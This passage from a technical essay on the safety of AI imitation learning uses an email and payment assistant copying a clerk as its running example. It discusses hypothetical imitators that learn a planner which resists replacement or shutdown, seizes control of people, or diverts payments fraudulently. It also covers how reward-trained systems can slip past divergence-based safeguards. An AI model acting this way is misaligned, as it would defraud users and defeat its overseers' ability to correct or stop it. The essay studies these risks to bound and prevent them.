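The three clerks show that harmless pieces can fit together, but not why an imitator would keep choosing pieces that do. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, proposes that the cause could be planning. People make decisions partly by planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict those decisions should learn something close to a human planning process. It is unlikely to match that process exactly. For instance, a person might plan over a limited period, while the model learns to plan without that limit.

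A clerk might want the firm's accounts in order by the end of the month. A planner that wanted them in order indefinitely would handle most invoices the same way, but it would also have a reason to stop the firm from replacing it. Its deviations from the clerk's behavior would then push toward the same outcome because they would serve the same plan.

Krueger is uncertain how serious this problem is. He allows that mistakes in imitating people may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the kinds of model they train to avoid planners. He also notes that people may act on information the model lacks, which could lead it to a very different account of their decisions.

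Cohen and Hutter answer a version of his argument in which an imitator might learn to "achieve this goal as well as possible" because that is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would". The best way to guarantee almost any goal might be to take control of humanity. They reply that human records are full of evidence against the simpler idea. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper do not first take over the world to make sure they get it right. An explanation in which people behave normally in most situations but plan perfectly in a few would be needlessly complicated.

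They also consider whether a messy learning system might settle on a dangerous explanation that is only a small change away from the correct one. They argue that an advanced system would probably make that change, because training selects explanations by how well they fit the data.

This works well against a planner that behaves unlike any human in the records. It is less convincing against Krueger's example of a missing time limit. If the monthly planner and the indefinite planner make the same choices in every recorded situation, nothing in the data would lead training to replace one with the other. They might differ only when someone tries to shut the assistant down, and the clerk's files are unlikely to contain an equivalent case. A preference for simple explanations could even favor the indefinite planner.

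Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, makes a related argument that an imitator able to simulate a person working out how to reach a goal contains the ability to do such reasoning. That reasoning might lead to the conclusion that gaining control over people is useful. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator needs to reproduce only human reasoning, which is often lazy and incomplete. They add that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. Part of the imitator might calculate which emails would get a factory built, but nothing would happen unless the system sent them.

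That distinction is weaker for an assistant with access to email and payments, because some of its outputs take effect in the world. Given Cohen and Hutter's point, the critic must still explain why the assistant would send the emails in the dangerous plan when the clerk would not. One possible explanation is that the assistant copied the clerk's goals or time horizon incorrectly, which returns to Krueger's argument.

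Yudkowsky has also asked how quickly imitation becomes unsafe as the copy becomes less exact. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. A copy that differed only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe too. But a copy that merely convinced a human judge could have any flaw the judge couldn't detect. He compares this with a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Testing can confirm that it solves the puzzle but may not reveal that it also manipulates the computer's memory to send radio signals.

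Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and did not want to rely on it. He aimed to train imitators that might make many mistakes but would contain no process working toward a harmful goal, so the cause of the errors mattered more than their number.

### Accidents without an aim

Errors that share no cause or direction can still do serious harm. *How Complex Systems Fail* (Cook, 1998) describes how this happens in systems such as medicine, transport and power generation. These systems are dangerous, so people protect them with backup equipment, training, rules and checks. These defenses stop most failures. Disasters happen when several small, apparently harmless failures combine to get past every defense. No single failure is enough to cause the disaster, but all of them are necessary.

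Suppose the email assistant saves a new account number under the wrong supplier's name. The manager who usually checks such changes is on leave, and the bank's system for matching names to accounts is down. The supplier's complaint about the missing money goes to a mailbox that nobody reads, so the firm pays the wrong account for months. No one planned this, and the assistant's error had no particular tendency to help a fraudster.

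Cook, a physician, states that single failures are not enough to cause a catastrophe. This supports the view that serious harm usually requires several failures, but not the view that they must all be deviations by the imitator or point in the same direction. In the example, the assistant made one mistake, and the other failures came from the people and systems around it.

Cook also argues that complex systems always contain hidden faults and keep running despite them. If a bad payment has to get past four independent checks, and each misses one bad payment in a hundred, the chance of it passing all four is one in 100 million. But if three of the checks have already stopped working without anyone noticing, the chance is one in a hundred. An assistant that handles thousands of payments a week would soon let a bad one through.

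Using the same model for several jobs would also weaken the defenses. If a firm uses copies of one assistant to prepare payments, review them and audit the accounts, the copies may all miss the same error. Hubinger and Mikulik's concern about networks that share errors applies here, even if none of them has a harmful goal. Cook similarly warns that new technology can remove frequent small failures while introducing rare, much larger ones.

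Cook's account is a short set of general principles drawn from experience with accidents, and it gives no statistics on how often disasters need several failures. It also concerns heavily defended systems, so it does not rule out serious harm from one step where defenses are few, as with the 480,000-euro payment.

Such accidents show that serious harm doesn't require many deviations in one direction, but they do little to undermine the narrower claim that coherent harmful behavior does. If the manager returned early and corrected the supplier's account, nothing in the accident would lead the assistant to undo the correction or find another way to divert the money. To explain how a system could keep overcoming such obstacles, critics still need a cause that directs the later steps, such as a hidden planner or a consistent error in what the imitator has learned.

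It can be hard to tell an accident from coherent behavior after the fact. Cook warns that knowing the outcome makes earlier events seem more significant than they did at the time. An investigator who knows the money is missing may see the wrong account number, the missed check and a reassuring email as parts of a deliberate fraud. Running the assistant many times from the same starting point, as Hägele and colleagues do with their models, would give better evidence.

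## How much deviation a harmful outcome requires

The danger of scattered deviations depends on how much they change the probability of harm. An identity from reinforcement learning theory gives that change exactly, with a separate term for each step.

### Dividing the added risk among the steps

Suppose the assistant makes the first k choices of a working week and then hands over to the clerk, who makes the rest. If k is zero, the chance of harm is the clerk's. If k covers the whole week, the chance is the assistant's. Moving the handover one step later changes who makes a single choice, because the assistant still makes every choice before it and the clerk still makes every choice after it. The effect on the chance of harm depends on how differently the two would choose at that step, and on how likely harm is after each action once the clerk has taken over. Adding up these effects as the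 handover moves from the start of the week to the end gives

$$\Pr_{\text{imitator}}(\text{harm})-\Pr_{\text{demonstrator}}(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t\sum_a\big(p(a\mid h_t)-q(a\mid h_t)\big)\,H(h_t,a)\Big].$$

Here p is the imitator's policy, q is the demonstrator's, and $h_t$ is the history before step t. $H(h_t,a)$ is the chance of harm after action a if the demonstrator makes every later choice. The average is over the histories the imitator produces.

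*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces this result, the performance difference lemma, to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford in 2002. Researchers usually state it for rewards. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) uses the form above to compare a learner with an expert. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) proves a version for processes in which the next event can depend on the entire history, as in an exchange of emails.

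At any step, the imitator's deviations sum to zero across the available actions, because raising the probability of one action lowers the probability of others. If harm is equally likely after every action, the step therefore contributes nothing, however large the deviations are. With two actions, the step's contribution is the extra probability the imitator gives the riskier one, multiplied by the difference in risk between them. For example, the assistant pays the invoice with the changed account number 5% of the time, and the clerk pays it 1% of the time. If paying leads to a loss in 90% of cases and holding the invoice does in 2%, the contribution is 0.04 × 0.88, or about 0.035.

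Directed deviations add up because their terms have the same sign, whereas the positive and negative terms from undirected deviations largely cancel. At a decisive step, H differs so much between actions that one term can account for nearly all of the change.

Total divergence can be low even when the divergence at one step is large. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* with two policies that differ in only one rare context. The divergence in that context is 1 nat, so the total in nats equals the probability of reaching it, which can be arbitrarily small. Suppose the request for 480,000 euros arrives in one week out of a thousand. The clerk would release the money with probability 0.001 and the assistant with probability 0.5, and they behave identically otherwise. The divergence at that step is about 2.8 nats, which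 adds less than 0.003 nats to the weekly average. If 100,000 firms used the assistant for a week, about 100 would receive the request and about 50 would release the money.

### Ten thousand small choices

Suppose the clerk in the earlier example makes 10,000 decisions over a year instead of 400, again with even odds of trusting a supplier's explanation or investigating it. At the start of the year, no single decision is decisive. The firm suffers a serious loss if, by the end of the year, the clerk has trusted at least 500 more times than they have investigated. This difference has a standard deviation of 100, so it must be at least five standard deviations above its mean of zero, which has a probability of about $3\times10^{-7}$.

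Suppose an imitator's probabilities are off by 0.025 at every decision. If every error is toward trust, it trusts 52.5% of explanations, its expected lead is 500, and the chance of the loss is about 50%. If the direction of each error is random, the expected lead typically moves by only about 5, and the chance of the loss stays between roughly 2 and 4 in ten million. The table also includes two imitators whose errors only partly share a direction.

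| Decisions leaning toward trust | Expected lead | Chance of the loss | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as the clerk) | 0 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 12.5 nats |
| 60% | 100 | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 12.5 nats |
| 80% | 300 | 2.3% | 12.5 nats |
| 100% | 500 | 50% | 12.5 nats |

In every row but the first, the imitator diverges from the clerk by about 0.00125 nats per decision. Even a modest shared direction, such as a 60–40 split, multiplies the risk by about a hundred.

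Longer runs require less bias per decision. With a million decisions, five standard deviations is a lead of 5,000, and a steady bias of 0.0025 raises the chance of a lead that large to 50%. The total divergence is again 12.5 nats.

The identity also shows why the steady bias has such a large effect. The first decision changes the chance of the loss by about 3 in 100 million, because H is calculated as if the unbiased clerk makes the other 9,999. As the biased assistant continues, the lead grows, and each decision changes the chance more. Over the assistant's year, one decision changes the chance by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying that average by the bias of 0.025 and by 10,000 decisions gives the increase of 50 percentage points.

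It therefore matters whose histories go into the average. An evaluation that looks only at situations from the demonstrator's records, here the clerk's, can badly underestimate the risk. Her records are convenient because they already exist, but in her histories the lead stays near zero, and the same sum comes to only about 8 in a million. Li and colleagues study the error from this kind of shortcut in training language models, where the copy of a model that writes the text differs slightly from the copy that learns from it. The classical limit on the error grows with the square of the length. For 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each, it comes to 1,677. Their best limit for a similar case is about 4. The reward cannot exceed 1, so these limits do not rule out a serious underestimate.

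### The price of an event

Using the identity requires knowing how risky each action is, which nobody can calculate for a real firm. A cruder limit can be calculated from only the total divergence and the demonstrator's probability of causing the harm.

Suppose an auditor ignores everything about a run except whether the harm occurred. Discarding information cannot make two policies easier to tell apart, so the divergence between these two-outcome summaries is at most the total divergence, D. If the harm has probability r with the demonstrator and s with the imitator, then

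$$D\;\ge\; s\ln\frac{s}{r}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}.$$

Here the imitator is the first argument of D. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same inequality to show how far training must move a language model for it to go from rarely solving a certain mathematics problem to solving it reliably.

If the imitator makes the harm certain, s is 1 and the right-hand side becomes ln(1/r). For a harm that the demonstrator would cause one time in a billion, this is 20.7 nats, or about 0.002 nats a step over 10,000 steps. In a choice between two equally likely actions, a deviation of that size raises the probability of one action from 50% to about 53%.

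An imitator can cause the harm with exactly this much deviation by always behaving as the demonstrator would in the rare runs where she causes it. The steady bias in the last example is less efficient. Raising the chance of the loss to 50% requires at least 6.8 nats of deviation, but the biased assistant deviates by 12.5, partly because it keeps leaning toward trust when the lead is already large enough.

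The imitator must diverge from the clerk by the same total, 20.7 nats, whether it does so in one step or over 10,000. A single step that diverged this much would be an obvious departure from the clerk's behavior. If the divergence is spread out, a reviewer who looks at one step at a time would see almost no sign of it, but an auditor who knew the clerk's exact probabilities and read the whole run would have little doubt that the imitator had diverged.

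For intermediate cases, Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a simple upper limit. The terms s ln s and (1−s) ln(1−s) never add up to less than −ln 2, so dropping them from the inequality and allowing for that difference leads to

$$s\le\frac{D+\ln 2}{\ln(1/r)}.$$

The next table applies this to an event that the demonstrator causes one time in a billion. The third column gives the solution to the original, unsimplified inequality.

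| Total divergence | Simple limit on the imitator's chance | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 27% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 52% | 52% |

The deviation needed to produce an event grows slowly as the event becomes rarer. If the demonstrator is a thousand times less likely to produce it, the required deviation rises by only 6.9 nats. Random errors would complete the five-stage plan about 8 times in $10^{13}$ runs, but an imitator that starts with those errors needs at most 28 nats of further deviation to complete it with certainty.

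These sums are small for an assistant that writes a lot. The email assistant's 100 nats a week would be enough to guarantee an event that the clerk would cause about once in $10^{43}$ weeks. The assistant's total would have to be roughly 660 times lower, under about 0.15 nats, to guarantee that a one-in-a-billion event stays below 1% probability. The limit therefore offers little reassurance about realistic imitators, but it doesn't show that they are dangerous, because harmless differences could account for the whole total.

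Other ways of measuring the difference do not clearly help. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, compare KL divergence with a family of related measures. They show that for an event with original probability r, the highest probability a fixed KL budget D allows approaches D/ln(1/r) as r shrinks. Under the other measures, this maximum falls much faster. A budget of 1 in their version of the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily, can raise a one-in-a-billion event to only about 0.0045%.

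But chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence over a long run. When choices are independent, KL divergence adds from step to step, whereas one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies. The bias of 0.025 over 10,000 decisions gives a chi-squared divergence of about $7\times10^{10}$, so the corresponding upper limit on the chance of the loss is far above 100%.

Total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event, is an even worse safeguard. Keeping it below 1% still allows an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the reference policy, or no chance at all, to reach a probability of almost 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a reward-seeking system under such a limit would add probability only to the actions that earn the most reward. They prefer KL divergence with the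 system's policy as its first argument, because keeping it finite rules out any event that is impossible under the reference policy.

### Why the direction of the divergence matters

The deviation an event requires is measured by the divergence with the imitator first. Ordinary training minimizes the divergence with the demonstrator first, which barely penalizes the imitator for errors the demonstrator almost never makes. The table gives the minimum divergence in each direction when the demonstrator would cause the harm one time in a billion.

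| Imitator's chance of harm | Imitator first | Demonstrator first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 nats | 0.010 nats |
| 10% | 1.7 nats | 0.11 nats |
| 50% | 9.7 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 99% | 20.5 nats | 4.6 nats |

The last column would hardly change if the demonstrator's chance of causing the harm were one in a trillion, or zero, because it averages over the demonstrator's runs, which almost never include the harm. The penalty comes only from the imitator giving harmless behavior less probability than the demonstrator does. If the imitator shifts 1% of the total probability from harmless behavior to the harm, the penalty is about 0.01 nats.

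Cohen and colleagues, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry people much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people tolerate fairly common mishaps but may have very good reasons for keeping an event extremely rare. Both changes add about one percentage point, so the performance difference identity gives them equal weight. The rise from one in a billion requires about 39 times as much KL divergence as the other when the imitator is the first argument, but only about three times as much when the demonstrator is.

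Training also has to estimate the demonstrator-first divergence from a limited number of records. If the clerk would cause the harm in one week out of a billion, a million weeks of records have a 99.9% chance of containing no example. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports a related problem with language models. Its method estimates how often a model produces a rare event by training a second model to produce the event more often and then correcting for the difference. For one event, a penalty calculated on the first model's texts did not stop the second model from concentrating on a narrow range of versions of the event, because those texts almost never contained it.

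A penalty calculated on the second model's own texts worked better. Its estimates were 0.98 and 0.94 times the true probability, depending on which model came first in the comparison at each token. In that test, which model wrote the texts mattered more than which came first. This suggests that developers looking for new harmful behavior should compare the imitator with the demonstrator in situations the imitator creates.

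A model may also put probability in the wrong places because it is too limited to represent the demonstrator's behavior. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) considers behavior cloning from demonstrators who go around an obstacle on either side. A learner that cannot represent the two routes separately tends to interpolate between them, which leads it toward the obstacle. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) gives the general reason for language models that copy a teacher. The teacher-first divergence penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher might write, while the student-first divergence penalizes it for writing what the teacher never would. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) adds that, for some distributions, teacher-first fitting overestimates the probability of rare outcomes and student-first fitting underestimates it. Student-first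 fitting is safer against unfamiliar harms, but it may lead the learner to drop some of the demonstrator's legitimate behavior.

The direction also matters when developers train an imitator further on rewards and use a divergence penalty to keep the product close to the imitator. If the imitator sometimes pays an invoice that the clerk never would, a product that matches the imitator perfectly still has an infinite product-first divergence from the clerk. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen and colleagues) uses this kind of case to show that the product can be far from the clerk even when it is close to the imitator and the imitator is close to the clerk in the direction that training controls.

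They also show that reward-seeking behavior can diverge little from the imitator. Their imitator is an ideal reasoner that considers every computable description of the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. For each description of the clerk, another makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event, such as the first invoice in a cryptocurrency, and from then on predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the second description has about a billionth of the first one's weight, and no record from before the event can distinguish them. A product that makes the switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 21 nats, no matter how long it continues afterward.

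More training data raises the divergence a harmful outcome requires only by leaving fewer simple unprecedented events, and the paper proves that this happens extremely slowly. For this reason, and after training a language model under a fixed divergence budget, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch total divergence instead of divergence per token. Real language models are not ideal reasoners, so the theorem does not give the required divergence for any of them.

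### An imitator with a guarantee

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* describes an imitator that avoids this problem in theory. It gives each action the lowest probability that any leading model assigns it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues prove limits on how often it asks and on how much more likely it can make a harmful event.

The imitator ranks its models by weight and updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third model qualifies because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99, but the fourth doesn't, since 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The fourth would be included if α were 0.01 or less.

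Four of the paper's theorems bear on harm. Let w be the weight that the true model of the demonstrator has at the start, and let |A| be the number of available actions. Theorem 1 limits the number of questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited run is at most

$$S=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

This sum is finite, so questions must become rarer over time, though they may never stop. Theorem 2 shows that the true model stays in the top set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w.

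As long as the top set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action is at most the demonstrator's. The imitator takes each action itself with that lowest probability. With probability θ, it instead asks the demonstrator, who chooses as usual. Its overall probability for any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times hers, and this factor approaches 1 as the questions become rarer.

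Theorem 4 turns this into a limit on total divergence, with the imitator first. The limit grows with the number of steps t only as $t^{2/3}$, so the average per step eventually falls to zero. Like Theorem 5, it also requires a fair setting, in the sense explained earlier. Theorem 5 covers a single harmful event. If the demonstrator would cause the event within t steps with probability r, the chance that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the top set is at most

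$$\frac{t^2S}{\Big(\ln\dfrac{t^2S}{27r}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}S^{1/3}}{3r^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^{3}}.$$

This limit goes to zero as r does. If the demonstrator would never cause the harm, neither will the imitator, except in the unlikely case that the true model drops out of the top set. Unlike the earlier theoretical work Cohen and colleagues review, their result does not require a maximum amount of harm or an environment that restarts after each attempt.

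But for events that are just very unlikely, the limit is extremely loose. In a favorable case with two actions, a starting weight of 0.1 for the true model, an α of 0.001 and a run of 100 steps, Theorem 2 gives a 99% chance that the true model stays in the top set, but S is about $5\times10^{11}$. The limit in Theorem 5 then falls below 100% only if r is below roughly $e^{-170{,}000}$, a decimal point followed by about 74,000 zeros. For the limit to be 1% or less, r would have to be below about $e^{-796{,}000}$. If the demonstrator chose between the two actions by tossing a fair coin, any particular sequence of 100 choices would have a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about $e^{-69}$, so the theorem would not restrict anything she could do.

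The factor of 1 + θ gives a much better limit for short runs. Since θ cannot exceed 1, each step at most doubles the probability of a sequence of events, and 100 steps multiply it by at most $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. An event with a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the demonstrator would then have a probability of at most about one in 8 billion under the imitator, provided the true model stays in the top set. With these settings, Theorem 5 gives the stronger limit only after about 1.5 trillion steps.

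The looseness comes partly from the proof. Theorem 1 limits only the average number of questions, and a rare harmful event might happen mainly in runs where the imitator keeps asking for much longer than normal. The proof has to allow for this, and the allowance grows as the event becomes rarer. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α and w a weakness and do not know whether a better limit is possible. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while first, which would usually raise the weight of the true model. If that brought w to 0.9 and α rose to 0.009, the threshold would improve to about $e^{-10{,}200}$, which is still far too small to be useful.

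Their simulation results are more encouraging. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and passes on the restaurant preferences of three demanding clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit from Theorem 1 for the same setup is above $10^{50}$. The theorems may greatly understate the method's safety, but the simulation is tiny, and the true demonstrator was among the models by design.

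The method could also repair the safeguard for products trained on rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if the true model is in the top set, a product diverges from this cautious imitator at least as much as it diverges from the demonstrator. Limiting divergence from the imitator therefore also limits divergence from the demonstrator. The product may sometimes have no acceptable action, and it must then stop or ask for help. The exact method also requires too much computation, and nobody has found a reliable approximation. A collection of separately trained networks might work, but where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend it without a strong argument that the collection covers every plausible account of the demonstrator.

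These guarantees all assume that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models. The set of candidates can be very broad, such as every program that runs within a certain time, but then the true model may start with a tiny weight. If describing the clerk takes 1,000 bits, her model's starting weight w is around $10^{-301}$, and the threshold in Theorem 5 becomes e raised to a negative exponent more than 400 digits long. If the set doesn't include a true model of her, the surviving models may share a mistake about her. Their predictions would then agree, and the imitator would act on the mistake without querying her. Cohen and colleagues think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if the closest available model of the demonstrator rarely causes harm, but they do not prove it.

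## Whether one deviation leads to the next

As calculated earlier, the chance of completing the five-stage plan by accident is about $8\times10^{-13}$ if deviations are independent. If each completed stage gives the next a 50% chance of happening, the chance rises to about $6\times10^{-4}$, roughly 750 million times higher.

Even the first figure assumes that one stage sometimes follows another. In a 1,000-step run with independent deviations, the second stage follows the first about 0.5% of the time, and the next three stages follow about 0.3%, 0.25% and 0.2% of the time. The table shows how quickly the total rises when one stage makes the next more likely.

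| Chance that each stage leads to the next | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.5% (independent deviations) | $8\times10^{-13}$ |
| 1% | $1\times10^{-10}$ |
| 10% | $1\times10^{-6}$ |
| 50% | $6\times10^{-4}$ |
| 90% | 0.7% |

In these examples, one stage of the plan leads to the next. The effect is weaker if one mistake only makes mistakes of every kind more likely. Suppose the first mistake in a run raises the rate of mistakes from 1% to 10% for all later steps, but only one mistake in a thousand is the act the plan needs next. The chance of completing the plan is then about $5\times10^{-8}$, which is 60,000 times the chance with independent deviations but 1/12,000 of the chance if each stage led to the next half the time. Most research on compounding concerns this weaker effect.

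### One mistake and the rest of the run

An imitator's actions affect the situations it faces later, so it can end up in situations its demonstrator never faced. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound for this reason, and derived an upper bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the run's length.

Suppose a run has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses differently from the demonstrator with average probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encounters. The imitator's total loss then exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.0001, this limit is 1, while the maximum possible total loss is 100. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the excess would be at most Tε, or 0.01.

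The factor of 100 comes from the steps after the mistake. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1%. After a mistake, the imitator may be in a situation its training never covered and incur the full loss of 1 at every remaining step. If all the risk of a mistake is at the first step, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100, or 1. If the risk is the same at every step, about half the run remains on average when a mistake happens, and the expected loss is about 0.5.

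*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that some problems do produce quadratic growth. It cites a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence one item at a time. The example's formula matches a case where one error makes every later item wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same numbers, a system that makes 0.01 mistakes per run when it sees the correct previous items makes about 0.5 when it relies on its own predictions.

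The limit is lower when the demonstrator can recover from mistakes. Suppose that if she took over after any single wrong action, she could repair enough of the damage that the action added no more than u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues use the handover argument behind the performance difference identity to show that the excess is then at most uTε. If u is 2, the limit in the example falls from 1 to 0.02. Because u doesn't grow with the length of the run, doubling the length doubles the limit instead of quadrupling it. If she can't repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic limit returns.

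The better limit also requires that ε be the imitator's error rate in the situations the imitator itself creates. The clerk's files can't ensure that this rate is low, because if she almost never saves an account number under the wrong supplier, they contain few examples of how she would correct that mistake.

Ross and colleagues' solution, called DAgger, is to run the imitator, ask the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the training records and train again. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* For the email assistant, this would mean asking the clerk to show how she would fix the assistant's mistakes.

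### When the length of the run stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic growth depends partly on how developers train the imitator. The older analysis measures the share of steps at which the imitator chooses a different action. With n recorded runs, that share shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but not necessarily as the runs get longer, so the chance of at least one disagreement during a run can grow with its length, T.

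By contrast, minimizing the logarithmic penalty that language models use means choosing the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable, so it controls the difference between whole trajectories. Under the right conditions, the chance of any disagreement during a run shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with no factor of T.

The simplest case is a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation. Until the first disagreement, the imitator's run is identical to the one the demonstrator would have produced. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and it doesn't matter how badly the imitator behaves afterward. The expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by R, the most reward a whole run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, Foster and colleagues' limit on the loss is

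$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could learn. With a million possible policies, 10,000 recorded runs, an R of 1 and a δ of 1%, the loss is at most about 0.015, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

This result assumes that one of the possible policies matches the demonstrator exactly, and that neither the total reward nor the number of possible policies grows with the length of the run. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the limit grows in proportion to T, which still improves on T². Foster and colleagues expect the number of policies not to grow when the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the extra factor of T returns.

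The clerk also doesn't meet the condition of always acting the same way, since she may answer the same message by phone one day and in writing the next. For demonstrators like her, the limit can shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records instead of twice as many. If every step can earn a reward, the number of records needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that consulting the demonstrator during training cannot remove this growth in general, although it can help with particular kinds of policy.

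Real imitators don't exactly match the behavior they copy. A small remaining error at each step can then cause damage proportional to the length of the run, unless the best available policy meets a much stricter standard of closeness to that behavior.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to copy other networks of the same design. The loss did not grow noticeably with the length of the run when the networks had to make a simulated figure walk or play the Atari game *Beamrider*. It did grow when they had to close a series of brackets in the correct order, which the researchers attribute to longer series requiring a more complex demonstrator.

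### When errors grow faster

Robots choose among continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. If the demonstrator turns it 12 degrees and the imitator turns it 12.01, that counts as a disagreement, and one this small may occur at every step. A guarantee based on the chance of any disagreement is then useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors in such settings can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even if the machine being controlled is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. An error that grows by 10% a step, for example, is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

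In the proof, the imitator's records fit two different machines, each with its own demonstrator. The control that stabilizes one machine destabilizes the other, and the imitator cannot tell from the records which machine it will operate. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but would imitate the demonstrator poorly. Whichever demonstrator the imitator tries to copy, small errors grow on one of the machines.

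The result applies to imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues found ways around it, including committing to several actions at a time and using a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. In a 30-step simulation, errors built up strongly under ordinary behavior cloning. The diffusion policy did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate, and random actions eventually outperformed all the learned policies.

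Ordinary behavior cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the machine is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded data can avoid exponential growth in error in every case. The email assistant chooses among separate tokens, so its setting is closer to the one Foster and colleagues study.

Noise in the records creates another difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator whose intended action is sometimes replaced by a random one, as when a tired clerk makes a typing error. The goal is for the imitator to perform as well as the clerk would without these errors. An imitator that copied the records perfectly would have no per-step deviation from the clerk's actual behavior, but it would also copy her errors.

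Learning this from fixed records of a noisy demonstrator can provably take a number of runs that grows exponentially with the length of a run. If the noise replaces 1% of actions and a run has 1,000 steps, the exponential factor is about 24,000. If the imitator can instead ask the demonstrator about situations the imitator itself reaches, the number of runs needed grows at most with the square of the length. In tests on language models, using sums of 31 numbers and school math problems, asking the demonstrator during training worked much better than fixed records when the noise was high.

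All these results measure lost performance, which is different from coherent harm. A car that leaves the road at the first bend and stays in the grass performs very badly, but its errors don't serve a goal. An assistant that diverts one payment and handles everything else perfectly could lose very little performance.

The same mathematics applies to harm if each run is scored 1 when a fraud occurs and 0 otherwise. If the clerk always acts the same way in the same situation, the assistant's chance of committing fraud exceeds hers by at most its chance of disagreeing with her at least once during the run. In the example with 100 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, that is about 1%. This limit covers coherent harm only because it covers every possible consequence of a disagreement, so it is the same for an assistant that would carry on with a fraud as for one that would send a garbled email.

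### Language models that see their own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make more mistakes after seeing their own. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

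All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers, controlling what share of the replacements were wrong, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy had fallen by then even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the conversation caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers set that share themselves, differences in difficulty between conversations cannot explain the further drop.

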